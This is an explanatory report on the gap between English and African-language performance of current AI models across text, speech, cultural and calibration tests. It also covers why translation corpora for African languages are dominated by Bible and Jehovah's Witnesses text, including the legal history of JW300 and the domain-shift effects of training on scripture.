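AfroBench-Lite is a smaller, cheaper version of the benchmark with seven tasks in 14 African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo, Shona, Southern Sotho, Swahili, Wolof, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. Three of its test sets, for inference, general knowledge and mathematics, come from *IrokoBench*, whose own 2024 results are now only of historical interest. Azime and colleagues report these scores for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025:

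| Task | English | African average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants, such as freezing a bank account | 87.8 | 84.4 | 3.4 |
| Sorting sentences by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
| General knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 |
| Inference: whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 |
| School mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 |
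| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 | 25.8 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

The gaps are smallest on tasks that a model can do from one or two familiar words. For example, a sentence that contains the name of a football club is probably about sport. Inference and mathematics often depend on words such as "not", "each" or "fewer", and a model that misreads one of them gets the answer wrong.

The average gap is probably larger than the measured 14 points, because some of the English scores look wrong. Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, scored 93.7 on English reading comprehension, about 20 points more than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 most likely gave many correct answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. Meta's Llama 4 scored only 11.2 on general knowledge in English, below the 25 expected from guessing among four options. GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, averaged 85.1 in English and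 66.0 in the African languages, a gap of 19 points. The gap is five points smaller for GPT-4.1, but four of those points come from its lower English score.

The translation scores in the table should also be compared with caution. The English score presumably comes from translating French into English, which is an easy pair, while the African score comes from translating English or French into 14 different languages. The change over time is more informative. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the African score rose from 43.6 to 47.3 and the English score from 70.2 to 73.1, so the gap only narrowed from 26.6 points to 25.8. The gap in recognising what a user wants fell from 7.8 points to 3.4 between the same two models.

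A model's English score is a poor predictor of its score in African languages. Gemma 2 27B averaged 80.6 in English, almost the same as GPT-4.1, but only 43.5 in the African languages. Its successor, Gemma 3 27B, reached 52.6 in the African languages with no gain in English.

Average scores for the 14 languages also overstate translation quality across the continent. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 49.6 when translating into them, but 32.0 when Beyene and colleagues tested it on all the African languages in FLORES-200. Small differences in source languages and scoring may account for a few points of this drop. The rest comes from the choice of languages, and those outside the 14 must average below 30.

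### From Swahili to Fon

Swahili had the best overall results of the 14 languages and Wolof the worst. Ojo and colleagues relate this to the amount of web text in each language, which they put at roughly 2.4 gigabytes for Swahili and 5 megabytes for Wolof, a ratio of almost 500 to one.

The size of the gap between languages depends on the task. Azime and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.0 sorted sentences by topic, Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic scored about level with English, while Wolof, Luganda and Oromo scored lowest. In translation, Swahili scored well ahead of all the others. Amharic dropped sharply, and Yoruba did about as badly as Wolof, even though far more text exists in Yoruba.

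These two languages may help explain why GPT-4o's translation scores correlated less closely with the amount of text than its topic scores did. But with 14 languages, the difference could easily be chance. By a standard approximation, the true rank correlation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.95 for topics and from about 0.2 to 0.9 for translation.

Azime and colleagues suspect that the models split Amharic's script into tokens badly. The scoring may also lower Amharic's results, because each character stands for a consonant and a vowel together. One wrong vowel makes the whole character wrong, whereas in Swahili the consonant would still count. For Yoruba, Azime and colleagues blame known errors in FLORES-200. Missing or wrong tone marks would also lower the score. In a separate task, Ojo and colleagues removed the accents from sentences in Yoruba and four other African languages and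 had models put them back. GPT-4o scored 54.9, while a much smaller model they fine-tuned for the task scored 79.4. Five worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by about eight points, so its low score was partly due to unfamiliarity with the task.

Nilotic languages, which include Luo, are another weak spot. Beyene and colleagues compared language families using only languages that also have speech recordings. Translating into English, Gemini scored 65.2 for Indo-European languages, 51.0 for Atlantic-Congo languages (the large family that includes Wolof, Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu) and 39.9 for Nilotic languages. On reading comprehension, it scored 87.8%, 73.4% and 58.0% respectively. Gemini still identified the language of a Nilotic sentence correctly 99.2% of the time, so a model may identify a language reliably even when its comprehension is poor.

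When prompted in some African languages, models often don't reply in the same language. Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in many African languages and used a language identifier to check the replies. The model nearly always replied in Swahili when prompted in Swahili. In Fon, Sotho, Swati, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara, it frequently refused or switched to another language, usually English. The identifier makes mistakes on small languages, so some correct replies may have counted as failures, especially in languages with close relatives, such as Sotho, which could be mistaken for Tswana. The result for Fon agrees with the low ratings that speakers gave translations into Fon.

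Most African languages are not included in these comparisons. Even in AfroBench, about 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets. The languages with the worst results are therefore only the worst among those tested.

### What newer models have closed

Progress is clearest on multiple-choice questions. In 2024, OpenAI published results on school science questions in English and five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, answered 80.3% correctly in English and 62.1% in Swahili. In Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba, it got 26% or 27%, about the same as guessing. It got only 6.1% in Amharic, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, got 42.7% in Amharic and 58.5% in Hausa.

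The gap has since narrowed on harder questions too. On AfriMMLU, the general-knowledge test from *IrokoBench*, GPT-4o scored 88.0% in English and 63.1% in African languages. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.0% and 83.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, which reduces the gap from 25 points to 10.5. On inference, the gap fell from 23 points to 13, while the English score barely changed. The two teams used different prompts and averaged over slightly different sets of languages, but this is unlikely to explain a 20-point rise in the general-knowledge score for African languages.

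Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports an average of 94.0% on Global MMLU, a version of a similar exam in 42 languages that include Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Anthropic gives only the average, which could hide much lower scores in those three languages. If the other 39 averaged 95%, these three would average about 81%. Even that would be far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's near-chance scores, so the best models have closed much of the gap on exam questions.

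Scores for individual languages suggest that the progress is uneven. Interfaze's *Multilingual Q&A* page lists its own model at 91.9% in French, 89.8% in Swahili and 83.9% in Yoruba on another translated exam. The company ranks itself first, which is a reason to distrust the ranking, but it has less reason to exaggerate the difference between Swahili and Yoruba. Newer models do not always score much higher. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 did only marginally better in Swahili and Yoruba than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The standard version did slightly worse than o3 in all 13 languages OpenAI tested.

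A high exam score doesn't show that a model can write the language. The model only picks one of four letters for each question, so it could do very well in Yoruba and still write Yoruba that a speaker would find hard to read. The translation scores above come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they probably understate what the best current systems can do and can't show how far the gap in translation has narrowed since. Broad tests lag behind new models partly because they are expensive. Ojo and colleagues paid about $2,500 each to run AfroBench on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

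### Speech

Many people speak an African language that they seldom read or write, so speech matters more than the usual focus on text suggests. Beyene and colleagues measured speech recognition by character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error rate of 18.0% in African languages and 7.3% in those of western, northern and southern Europe. The audio version of GPT-4o had rates of 60.1% and 12.4% respectively, and a transcript with a 60% error rate is useless for most purposes.

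Qwen 2 Audio, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an error rate of 83.9% in African languages and never correctly identified any of them from a recording. Its gap is smaller only because its error rate in the European group was also high, at 62.6%.

The gap in translation is also wider for speech than for text. The recordings are of people reading FLORES sentences aloud, so the same model can be tested on the same sentences in both forms. For Indo-European languages, Gemini's score into English fell from 65.2 with text to 59.1 with speech. For Atlantic-Congo languages, it fell from 51.0 to 33.2, about three times as much. A phone service that translates spoken Luganda would therefore work considerably worse than you would expect from the text scores.

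### Questions about local culture

Nearly all these tests consist of sentences or exam questions translated from English. Tonja and colleagues instead had native speakers of 15 African languages write questions about pictures relating to their own cultures. Each language has about 500 questions, with parallel English versions, and the speakers also recorded the questions. The models were given the country each picture related to and chose among four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

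| Model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8 | 31.3 |

Gemini answered questions about pictures almost as well in African languages as in English. When bilingual speakers checked a sample of its free-form answers in eight languages, it did better in the African languages than in English. But the same model scored 10 to 13 points lower in African languages than in English on general knowledge and inference, so the small gap on picture questions doesn't mean that it understands them equally well. A picture may give away the answer whatever the language of the question, and a question in Igbo may contain the local name of an object that can only be described in English.

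When the questions came without answer options, Gemini got about 38% right in English. The smaller open models got between 9% and 24% right in English and 2% to 5% when they heard the questions in an African language. They mostly failed to recognize the speech, before they could apply any cultural knowledge. The Qwen models identified the spoken language only 2% to 4% of the time, and the open models' transcripts had word error rates of 85% or more.

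Tonja and colleagues conclude that language is a bigger obstacle than culture, but their comparison can't support this. They found that models' scores drop more from English to African languages on general tests than on cultural questions. A model that has never learned about a Tigrinya custom will fail a question about it in both English and Tigrinya, so the difference between its scores will be zero. Low English scores on the cultural questions are better evidence of missing cultural knowledge, and by that measure even Gemini lacks a lot of it.

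### Can a model's confidence be trusted?

An error-prone model can still be useful if it is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A school or government office could then use the confident answers and pass the rest to a person. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested whether this works for open models in 16 African languages, mainly with AfriMMLU questions.

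The study also found that increasing a model's size improved accuracy much less in African languages than in English. Going from the version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to the one with 32 billion raised accuracy from 55% to 82% in English, but only from 30% to 39% in African languages. Guessing would give 25%. The likely reason is that a larger model learns more from the text it has, and these models had little text in African languages.

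Grimbly measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. A randomly picked correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in African languages, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

To work out the practical cost, Grimbly had each model answer only its most confident questions in an African language and calculated how many it could answer without exceeding its error rate in English. In symbols:

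coverage = max{κ : r(κ) ≤ r_English}

Here κ is the share of questions answered, r(κ) is the error rate on that share, and r_English is the error rate on all the English questions. Coverage averaged 7.6% across seven models, so a person would have to answer more than 90% of the questions on average.

Low accuracy explains about half of the shortfall. If a model gets a share *a* of the African questions right and a share *A* of the English ones, it can answer at most *a*/*A* of the African questions before its error rate passes the English level, even if it gives every correct answer a higher confidence score than any wrong one. African accuracy was about half of English accuracy, so this limit was 50.8%. The further drop to 7.6% comes from confidence scores that separate correct answers from wrong ones poorly.

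A common fix is to rescale the confidence values so that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Rescaling made the values far more accurate but left coverage unchanged, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Asking the models to state their confidence in words worked even worse in African languages.

It is less clear whether the models judge their own answers badly in African languages or simply find the questions harder there. When Grimbly compared answers in African languages with answers to only the hardest English questions, chosen to equalize accuracy, the difference in ranking almost disappeared. When it instead matched questions by how often other models got them wrong, between 54% and 91% of the difference remained. But the models still got fewer African-language questions right at nearly every level of difficulty, so neither comparison settles the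 matter. The answer would be useful to developers because, if harder questions are the whole cause, a model that learns the language better will also produce more useful confidence values.

Translating the questions into English with NLLB-200 raised accuracy by nine points and closed about a quarter of the difference in ranking at equal difficulty. This suggests that reading the language is part of the problem, although the translations also contained errors.

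These results apply to open models of up to 32 billion parameters, which an organisation can run on its own computers without sending data abroad. Larger commercial models start with much higher scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 83.5% and 94.0% on AfriMMLU, which gives a ceiling of 89% under the same formula. How close Gemini could come to that ceiling depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in African languages, which Grimbly did not test.

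## Why is so much of the translated text religious?

A translation system can only learn from what people have already translated, and in hundreds of African languages that means the Bible. More than 750 African languages have a Bible translation, according to the doctoral thesis *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025). Many of these translations must be partial, because the thesis also reports that only about 700 languages worldwide have a complete Bible. Most other African languages probably have no parallel text of a useful size.

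### Missions, dialects and spelling

Nineteenth-century Protestant missionaries wanted converts to read scripture for themselves. Where a language had no alphabet, they devised one, opened schools to teach it and printed the books that pupils read. The Bible was often the first long book in the language. Africans did much of the translating. For example, Samuel Ajayi Crowther, a Yoruba clergyman, led the work on the Yoruba Bible.

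Ethiopian Christians had scripture in Ge'ez many centuries before European missionaries arrived, and Muslims wrote Hausa and Swahili in Arabic script before colonial rule. Little of this older writing exists in digital form with a translation, so it has added almost nothing to parallel corpora.

Missions also had to choose which dialect to print, and they often chose the one spoken around their station. The Basel Mission, a Swiss society, had its base in Akuapem, a small kingdom in the hills north of Accra, and published a complete Bible in Akuapem Twi in 1871. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes Akuapem as the historical literary standard, although more people use Asante Twi in daily life. The Anglican translators of the 1913 Igbo Bible instead blended several dialects into "Union Igbo", which nobody spoke at home. A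 system trained only on that Bible would write in the same blend.

Missionaries' spelling choices also still affect training data. The dots under Yoruba vowels, which many people leave out when they type, go back to the Anglican mission of the 1850s. French Protestants devised the spelling that Lesotho still uses for Southern Sotho, while South Africa later adopted a different one. The greeting written *lumela* in Lesotho is written *dumela* in South Africa, so a model has to learn two spellings of one spoken word.

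Åkerman, Baines and colleagues (2023), in *The eBible Corpus*, call Bible translation historically "foundational" to standardising languages. Several of them work for SIL International, a Christian organisation that supports Bible translation, but the history of Twi supports their claim. A written standard helps machine translation by keeping spelling consistent, but it disadvantages speakers of other dialects, whose words seldom appear in the corpus.

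Broadcasters, publishers and governments have produced far less parallel text than Bible translators have. The thesis lists ten African languages in which the BBC publishes and eleven for Voice of America, but journalists usually write separate stories for each audience, so few sentences match across languages. Bible translators work through a whole book verse by verse, and donors pay for the work even if the language has few readers. According to Åkerman and colleagues, Bible translation is under way in more than 3,000 languages worldwide.

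### Why scripture suits machine training

Building a parallel corpus requires matching each sentence in one text with its translation in another. Automatic matching often gets this wrong on web pages, but Bibles come with numbered chapters and verses. Åkerman and colleagues put each translation into a file of 41,899 lines, with one line per verse. The third line of every file is Genesis 1:3, "Let there be light", in that file's language. A program can then pair any two files by line number alone, whatever the languages. The corpus covers 833 languages, which makes almost 350,000 possible language pairs, though many of the translations are incomplete.

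Verse numbering varies slightly between Bibles. English Bibles put the last six verses of Malachi in a fourth chapter, while Hebrew Bibles keep them in the third. Translators also sometimes merge two or three verses into one passage. Åkerman and colleagues converted every file to a single numbering scheme, put each merged passage on the line for its first verse and marked the lines for its other verses as part of the same range. A verse can contain several sentences or only half of one, so the matching is coarser than in a good sentence-by-sentence corpus.

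Researchers can also match recordings to verses. Issaka and colleagues cite BibleTTS, a project that did this with Bible readings in ten languages to train systems that read text aloud.

Scripture is attractive mainly because it exists in so many languages. The largest Bible collection that Åkerman and colleagues describe covers more than 1,600 of them, but it is not public. Their own corpus contains only texts with permissive licences, and roughly a quarter of its translations are in languages of Papua New Guinea, so it is less useful for Africa than its total number of translations suggests. The amount of text per language is also small, since a complete Protestant Bible has about 31,000 verses and the New Testament about 8,000, and a second translation adds new wording but no new subject matter.

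### A larger corpus from jw.org

Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination, publish their magazines in hundreds of languages on jw.org. Agić and Vulić (2019) built the parallel corpus JW300 from the site's articles, mostly from *The Watchtower* and *Awake!*. They split the articles into sentences and aligned these automatically for every pair of languages. Unlike the Bible, articles have no verse numbers, so alignment programs generally rely on clues such as sentence order and relative length.

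Agić and Vulić's poster for the paper lists 1.33 million articles, 109 million sentences and 1.48 billion tokens in total. That is an average of more than 300,000 sentences per language, or about ten Bibles' worth. Any two languages share only about 100,000 sentences on average, presumably because many articles exist in only one of them.

JW300 covers more than 300 languages, over 100 of them African. Most of its text comes from magazines, including lifestyle and opinion columns. An undated legal case study, *Masakhane*, wrongly describes the corpus as mostly Bible translations and gives its number of African languages as 300. According to the thesis, about 25 African languages had more than 200,000 sentence pairs with English. They include Tiv and Efik in Nigeria and Umbundu in Angola, which have very little other parallel text.

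The language count is inflated. Besides the Zambian Sign Language error, Kreutzer and colleagues found that all 48 of the corpus's sign language labels were on text in high-resource written languages, usually the country's most widely spoken one. Another 12 labels looked like varieties of Javanese but stood for unrelated dialects. The codes came from jw.org, and apparently nobody had checked them.

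In *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!*, Adelani, Alabi and colleagues (2022) gathered the parallel text they could find for 16 African languages. The table shows eight of them. Ewe, Fon and Ghomálá' (a language of Cameroon) are paired with French, and the other five with English. The news figures combine the training, development and test sentences.

| Language | Religious source | Religious pairs | News pairs |
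|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | JW300 | 872,000 | 34,408 |
| Tswana | JW300 | 870,000 | 4,940 |
| Zulu | JW300 | 667,000 | 5,737 |
| Ewe | JW300 | 618,000 | 5,003 |
| Hausa | JW300 | 236,000 | 5,898 |
| Fon | JW300 | 32,000 | 5,443 |
| Luganda | Bible | 31,000 | 7,075 |
| Ghomálá' | Bible | 8,000 | 4,795 |

Zulu and Ewe each had more than 100 religious pairs for every news pair. The imbalance had been even greater before Adelani and colleagues began their work, because they found existing news translations for only five of the 16 languages. For the other 11, including Ewe, Luganda and Ghomálá', they paid professional translators to produce between 5,000 and 8,000 sentences, which took one to four months. The Hausa training sentences counted as news came from the website of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, so some of them are probably religious too.

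Luganda had far more translated text available a few years earlier. It was one of the 25 African languages with more than 200,000 sentence pairs in JW300, but Adelani and colleagues could no longer obtain that part of the corpus and had to use the Bible's 31,000 verses instead.

### How Masakhane lost JW300

Masakhane trained many of its first translation systems on JW300, which used to be available from OPUS, a public library of parallel corpora. A volunteer could choose a language, download the sentence pairs with a ready-made script and train a model. This spared a community with little money the most expensive step, which was collecting translated text.

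Kathleen Siminyu and Melissa Omino, who both took part in what followed, described it at a conference in South Africa in January 2023. Siminyu was a researcher at Masakhane, and Omino was acting director of CIPIT, a centre for intellectual property and technology law in Nairobi. Hackett reported their account for EIFL, a library organisation that helped organise the conference.

As the project attracted interest, Masakhane asked CIPIT for legal advice about the data. CIPIT found a copyright notice on the Witnesses' website that expressly prohibited text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. CIPIT then asked the Witnesses for permission on Masakhane's behalf, but they refused. Siminyu said the answer was "still a blatant no", even after Masakhane had shown how much good the work had done. Masakhane stopped using the corpus but kept the models it had already trained.

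van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, a licence audit of more than twenty families of African corpora, reports that OPUS removed JW300 after a legal audit confirmed that the corpus broke the website's terms. This fits OPUS's published policy, which is to take down files if there is any doubt about their legality. The date is less certain. The *Masakhane* case study puts the legal audit in 2023, but Siminyu and Omino were already describing the audit, the request and the refusal in January of that year. Adelani and colleagues had found parts of the corpus missing in 2022. The audit therefore probably took place in 2022 or earlier.

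In *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (2024), Okorie and Masakhane co-founder Marivate write that losing JW300 had a major impact on research into African languages. They also describe the copyright holder as removing it from the public domain, though it had never legally been there. On their poster, Agić and Vulić gave its licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", after a Creative Commons licence that allows noncommercial reuse. But they did not own the articles, so they could not give others permission to reuse them.

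### Did the researchers need permission?

The researchers have a much better legal case for copying articles to train a model than for publishing the copies for others to download.

The Witnesses give their publications away, so they would lose no sales in either case. They say they want to control where the material appears. Their *Questions From Readers* mentions fraudulent websites and social media accounts in the organisation's name, and argues that online forums are the wrong setting for religious instruction. It allows readers to email a publication or share a link to it. Watchtower's *Terms of Use* for the denomination's app similarly allow people to download material for personal, noncommercial purposes but not to post it on any website. They also forbid distributing tools made to scrape the text.

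These rules are mainly about people reposting religious material, and Hackett's report gives no reason for the refusal to Masakhane. Still, a public download of 109 million sentences is reposting on a very large scale. A religious body may also reasonably object to having its words built into products it can't inspect. Okorie and Marivate quote an Igbo saying about people who recommend sharing property that isn't theirs. They direct it at outsiders who want African data to be open, but it also applies to the users of JW300.

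The researchers' case relies on exceptions to copyright. Legal scholars at the January 2023 meetings held that every copyright law in the world has at least one exception for research, scientific or private use, and that most African laws allow some copying of whole works for research (Flynn, 2023, *PIJIP's Right to Research in International Copyright Project Hosts Conferences*). If they are right, much of Masakhane's training may have needed no permission.

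Omino was more cautious. A researcher in the United States might reasonably rely on fair use, a flexible exception that courts apply case by case, but Kenya has a narrower exception and Ghana has no equivalent. Both views can be right, because many of the exceptions predate text mining, and a country may have one that seems helpful without anyone knowing how a court would apply it. Masakhane's volunteers also work in many countries, and copying that is lawful in one may be unlawful in another. For example, Nigeria made its exception more flexible in March 2023, but that change doesn't protect a volunteer in Accra.

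Most of these accounts come from the researchers' side. Flynn's project and EIFL both campaign for wider research exceptions, and Masakhane was a partner in the conference.

The *Masakhane* case study suggests that European or American law might have protected the work, though this is uncertain. The European Union has two copyright exceptions for text mining. One covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and a website's terms cannot override it, but a loose network of volunteers might not qualify. The other covers everyone unless the rights holder has opted out, which the notice on jw.org was probably meant to do. American courts have ruled both ways on whether training AI is fair use. Unless a rule like the EU's prevents it, a website's terms may also forbid by contract what copyright law would allow.

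Text-mining exceptions do little for the public download of JW300, because they generally allow researchers to copy works for analysis but not to republish them in full. Under the EU's research exception, each university would probably have had to collect its own copy of the articles from jw.org. That would have been a nuisance for a well-funded laboratory but a serious obstacle for students with slow connections, the kind of people JW300 had helped most.

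Beiter, a law professor, argues more broadly against strict copyright in such cases. Copyright gives publishers little reason to publish in neglected languages, just as patents give companies little reason to develop medicines for neglected tropical diseases. The Witnesses, for example, translate to spread their beliefs and would almost certainly continue without copyright. This answers the claim that copyright is needed to pay for the work, but not the objection of an owner who wants control over the text rather than income from it.

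Openly licensed Bibles have legal problems too. Of the 1,009 translations in the eBible corpus, 805 have a "no derivatives" licence, which restricts altered versions, and most of these also bar commercial use. Åkerman and colleagues describe the collection as unencumbered, but van Gassen holds that a no-derivatives clause prohibits even annotating a text or splitting it into tokens. The current Creative Commons licence, however, lets people make altered copies and forbids only sharing them, so training a model privately is legally safer than publishing an annotated Bible corpus.

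Licences also make it difficult to mix sources. Some require any adapted version to carry the same licence, while others forbid commercial use. Van Gassen points out that a single published dataset cannot combine texts under these two kinds of licence. A team that wanted to add everyday sentences to a Bible corpus might have to release the two separately.

### How much do newer corpora depend on scripture?

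Issaka and colleagues searched four databases in July 2026 for their review of research on Ghanaian languages. Twelve of the 36 core studies they identified used religious text as a primary source. Nine of these used the Bible, two used JW300 and one used Seventh-day Adventist study books.

At least 13 studies used religious text if test data count. The review's list of such studies omits *Nsanku*, the test built on Bible verses, though its table of results includes it. The review also counts studies rather than sentences, and some of the 12 it lists combined scripture with web pages or volunteers' translations, so it cannot show what share of the available text is religious.

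There are signs of change for the larger languages. Eleven of the 12 studies date from 2024 or earlier. A 2026 project in the review paid professionals for 41,513 sentence pairs between English and Twi, Fante, Ewe, Ga or Kusaal, or about 8,300 per language. The New Testament has roughly that many verses, so even a substantial commission produces much less text than a complete Bible.

Only a handful of the 36 studies cover languages outside Akan, the group that includes Twi and Fante. Few teams released their data, so the next team usually has to start again, and a Bible is often the easiest text to find. Text collected from the web includes scripture too, as the religious pairs among Adjovi and colleagues' references showed.

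Machine translation may further increase the supply of scripture. Åkerman and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB-200 on parts of the Bible that translators usually finish early and tested it on later ones. In one test, they trained the model on the Gospel of Mark and had it translate Matthew. If machine drafts save translators time, more languages will get a Bible sooner, and for many of them it will be the first parallel corpus.

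## What does religious training text do to a translation system?

A system trained on scripture translates new verses far better than news reports or hospital forms. Researchers call this loss of quality on a different kind of text "domain shift." It can happen in any language, but a developer working with English can fix it by adding news or medical text. If the Bible is the only book translated into a language, the developer has nothing to add until somebody pays for new translations.

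### How scripture becomes the default

Training on scripture skews the probabilities a translation system uses to choose each token. The system calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the source sentence and the translation so far, and usually outputs the most probable one.

The Bible never mentions vaccines, elections or phone batteries, so a system trained only on it has no examples of those words. Vocabulary gaps appear even between the two Testaments. *Context Volume Drives Performance* (2026), a study of systems that learn from the New Testament and then translate the Old, found that 8.1% of English words in other New Testament verses were absent from the training verses, compared with 25.9% in the Old Testament. Rates this high suggest that the study counted each distinct word once, rather than every occurrence. A newspaper's vocabulary presumably differs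 from the New Testament's even more than the Old Testament's does.

A system trained on religious text learns the scriptural translations of the words in it, so it may write "scroll" for "book" in a sentence about a library. It also learns scriptural sentence patterns. Many verses in older English Bibles begin with "And", so "And" becomes a probable first word for any sentence. Names are so common in scripture that the system can turn an unfamiliar foreign name into one that looks biblical.

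*Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) describes these biases in a corpus for Tangkhul, a language of north-eastern India. The corpus was mostly the Bible, with some conversations and stories. Its English side had many archaic words, an unusual number of names and a formal style full of passive verbs. The model translated a Tangkhul sentence meaning "Stop hanging out at night" as "No night exploration again?" The Bible may not have caused this error, since any poorly trained model can turn a command into a question.

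These effects reinforce each other. When a system doesn't recognise a word in the source, its choice of words depends more on which words usually follow each other in the training text.

### Sixteen languages, from scripture to news

The fullest measurement of domain shift in African languages dates from 2022 and used models that are now old. Adelani and colleagues started with M2M-100, a Meta translation model pretrained on 100 languages, including eight of the 16 African languages they studied. They fine-tuned it on religious sentence pairs alone, then compared its BLEU scores on religious text and on news. The table shows, for seven languages, the share of its BLEU score that the model lost when it translated news instead of religious text.

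| Language | Religious pairs | In M2M-100's pretraining? | BLEU lost on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghomálá' | 8,000 | No | 95.5% |
| Bambara | 28,000 | No | 93.5% |
| Luo | 31,000 | No | 93.5% |
| Tswana | 870,000 | Yes | 71% |
| Swahili | 872,000 | Yes | 69.3% |
| Zulu | 667,000 | Yes | 67% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23,000 | No | 59.3% |

At a loss of 95.5%, a system that scored 20 on religious text would score 0.9 on news.

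Adelani and colleagues conclude that more religious text reduces the loss. The figures are consistent with this, but M2M-100 had already had some training in the three languages with the most religious text, so the table can't separate the two causes. Nigerian Pidgin had the smallest loss despite its small corpus, probably because it takes most of its words from English.

A Luganda sentence from the news test meant "Murasaki Shikibu wrote the world's first full novel." The model trained only on religious text translated it as "And Murshach Shikib writes a full scroll of the first in all the earth." It made the Japanese novelist's name resemble that of the biblical Meshach, and it translated *ekitabo*, the ordinary Luganda word for a book, as "scroll". No model could have recovered "novel" with certainty, because the human translator had used the word for "book" when translating the English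 article into Luganda. After training on news as well, the model wrote "book" and spelled the name correctly.

In the other example, a Bambara sentence meant that a transition rested on three pillars. In the religious model's French translation, "the power of the middle" was on three locusts. "The power of the middle" is a literal translation, since the Bambara phrase combines words for "middle" and "power". The locusts are harder to explain, because pillars are common in the Bible. The Bambara Bible may use a different word or spelling for pillars, in which case the model would have had to translate an unfamiliar word from its pieces.

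### Why a few thousand news sentences counted for more

Adelani and colleagues then tried several ways of combining religious text with their small news corpus, which had between about 2,000 and 7,000 training sentences in every language except Swahili. These are M2M-100's average BLEU scores on news:

| Training text | Into African languages | Out of African languages |
|---|---|---|
| News only | 15.4 | 17.7 |
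| Religious and news mixed | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Religious, then news | 16.3 | 19.0 |
| Religious and news mixed, then news | 16.7 | 19.7 |

Adding up to 872,000 pairs of religious text to the news training data gave no benefit on average when translating into African languages, largely because the religious text far outnumbered the news. In Zulu, only about one training example in 190 was news, so nearly every adjustment to the network made scriptural wording more probable. A final round of training on news alone shifted the probabilities back toward news wording while keeping some of what the model had learned about the language.

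Religious text was therefore useful as a first stage, though the benefit varied widely. The last method raised the Tswana score from 24.7 with news alone to 31.9, while the Hausa score hardly changed. In the five languages that had only Bible verses, the gains were two points or less. The Tswana text came from JW300, whose magazine articles cover more of daily life than the Bible does, so both its variety and its size may have helped.

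In a separate test on Bambara, Igbo and Swahili, 2,500 pairs of news sentences were enough for a pretrained model to beat a network trained from scratch on much more text, most of it religious. This comparison overstates the benefit of the news sentences, because the winning model was also pretrained. The mixed scores above come from a fairer test, since every version there started from M2M-100.

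Pretraining is also a large part of why so few sentences were enough. M2M-100 could already generate English and French and had learned from many other languages how translations correspond to their sources. It lacked the vocabulary and style of news, but a fairly small set of words makes up most of any kind of text. A few thousand news sentences contain the words for "police", "minister" and "percent" many times, whereas another hundred thousand verses would mostly repeat words already in the training data.

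Fine-tuning on the news sentences also improved translation of other kinds of text. M2M-100's score for English into Igbo rose from 2.8 to 19.9 on an earlier version of FLORES-200, and from 1.0 to 10.3 on religious text. Adelani and colleagues did not report how models trained on scripture scored on FLORES, so it is unclear whether news is better general training data or whether any good text would have produced much of the gain.

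Current large language models would seldom use a religious word for an ordinary thing in English, such as "scroll" for a novel. The risk is greater in African languages, where their training text may still be largely religious. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) cites an audit of a draft of MADLAD-400, a large web collection from 2023. The auditors found significant amounts of Bible text for 141 of its 498 languages and significant amounts of Jehovah's Witnesses text for 37.

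### A newer test in Guinea-Bissau

More than 90% of people in Guinea-Bissau speak Kiriol, a creole that takes most of its vocabulary from Portuguese. In *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) trained systems to translate between Kiriol and either Portuguese or English. They used no pretrained model, so their results show how much a system can learn from religious text alone.

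The translation systems were trained on about 29,000 Bible verses and 6,000 paragraphs from *The Watchtower*. They averaged 4.23 BLEU on a test of 1,000 example sentences from a Kiriol dictionary, such as "My grandfather suffered a heart attack."

Adding nearly 2,000 single words from the dictionary made little difference. Adding a few hundred of its example sentences raised the average score by 4.0 to 6.7 points, although 300 sentences were less than 1% of the training text. The best of these results came from repeating 600 sentences five times. Ten repetitions lowered the scores in most translation directions, perhaps because the systems had begun to memorise the sentences. Training on a mixture of all the available text gave a score of 11.9.

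A native speaker then rated 25 translations in each direction from systems trained with and without the 600 sentences, and the ratings were nearly the same. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both sets of translations were too poor for the improvement to show. The extra sentences were short and simple and came from the same book as the test, so the systems may also have learned the style of dictionary examples. Sentence length by itself made a difference, as systems trained on the shorter half of the religious sentences did better on the dictionary test than those trained on the longer half. The BLEU gain therefore probably overstates how much everyday Kiriol the systems learned.

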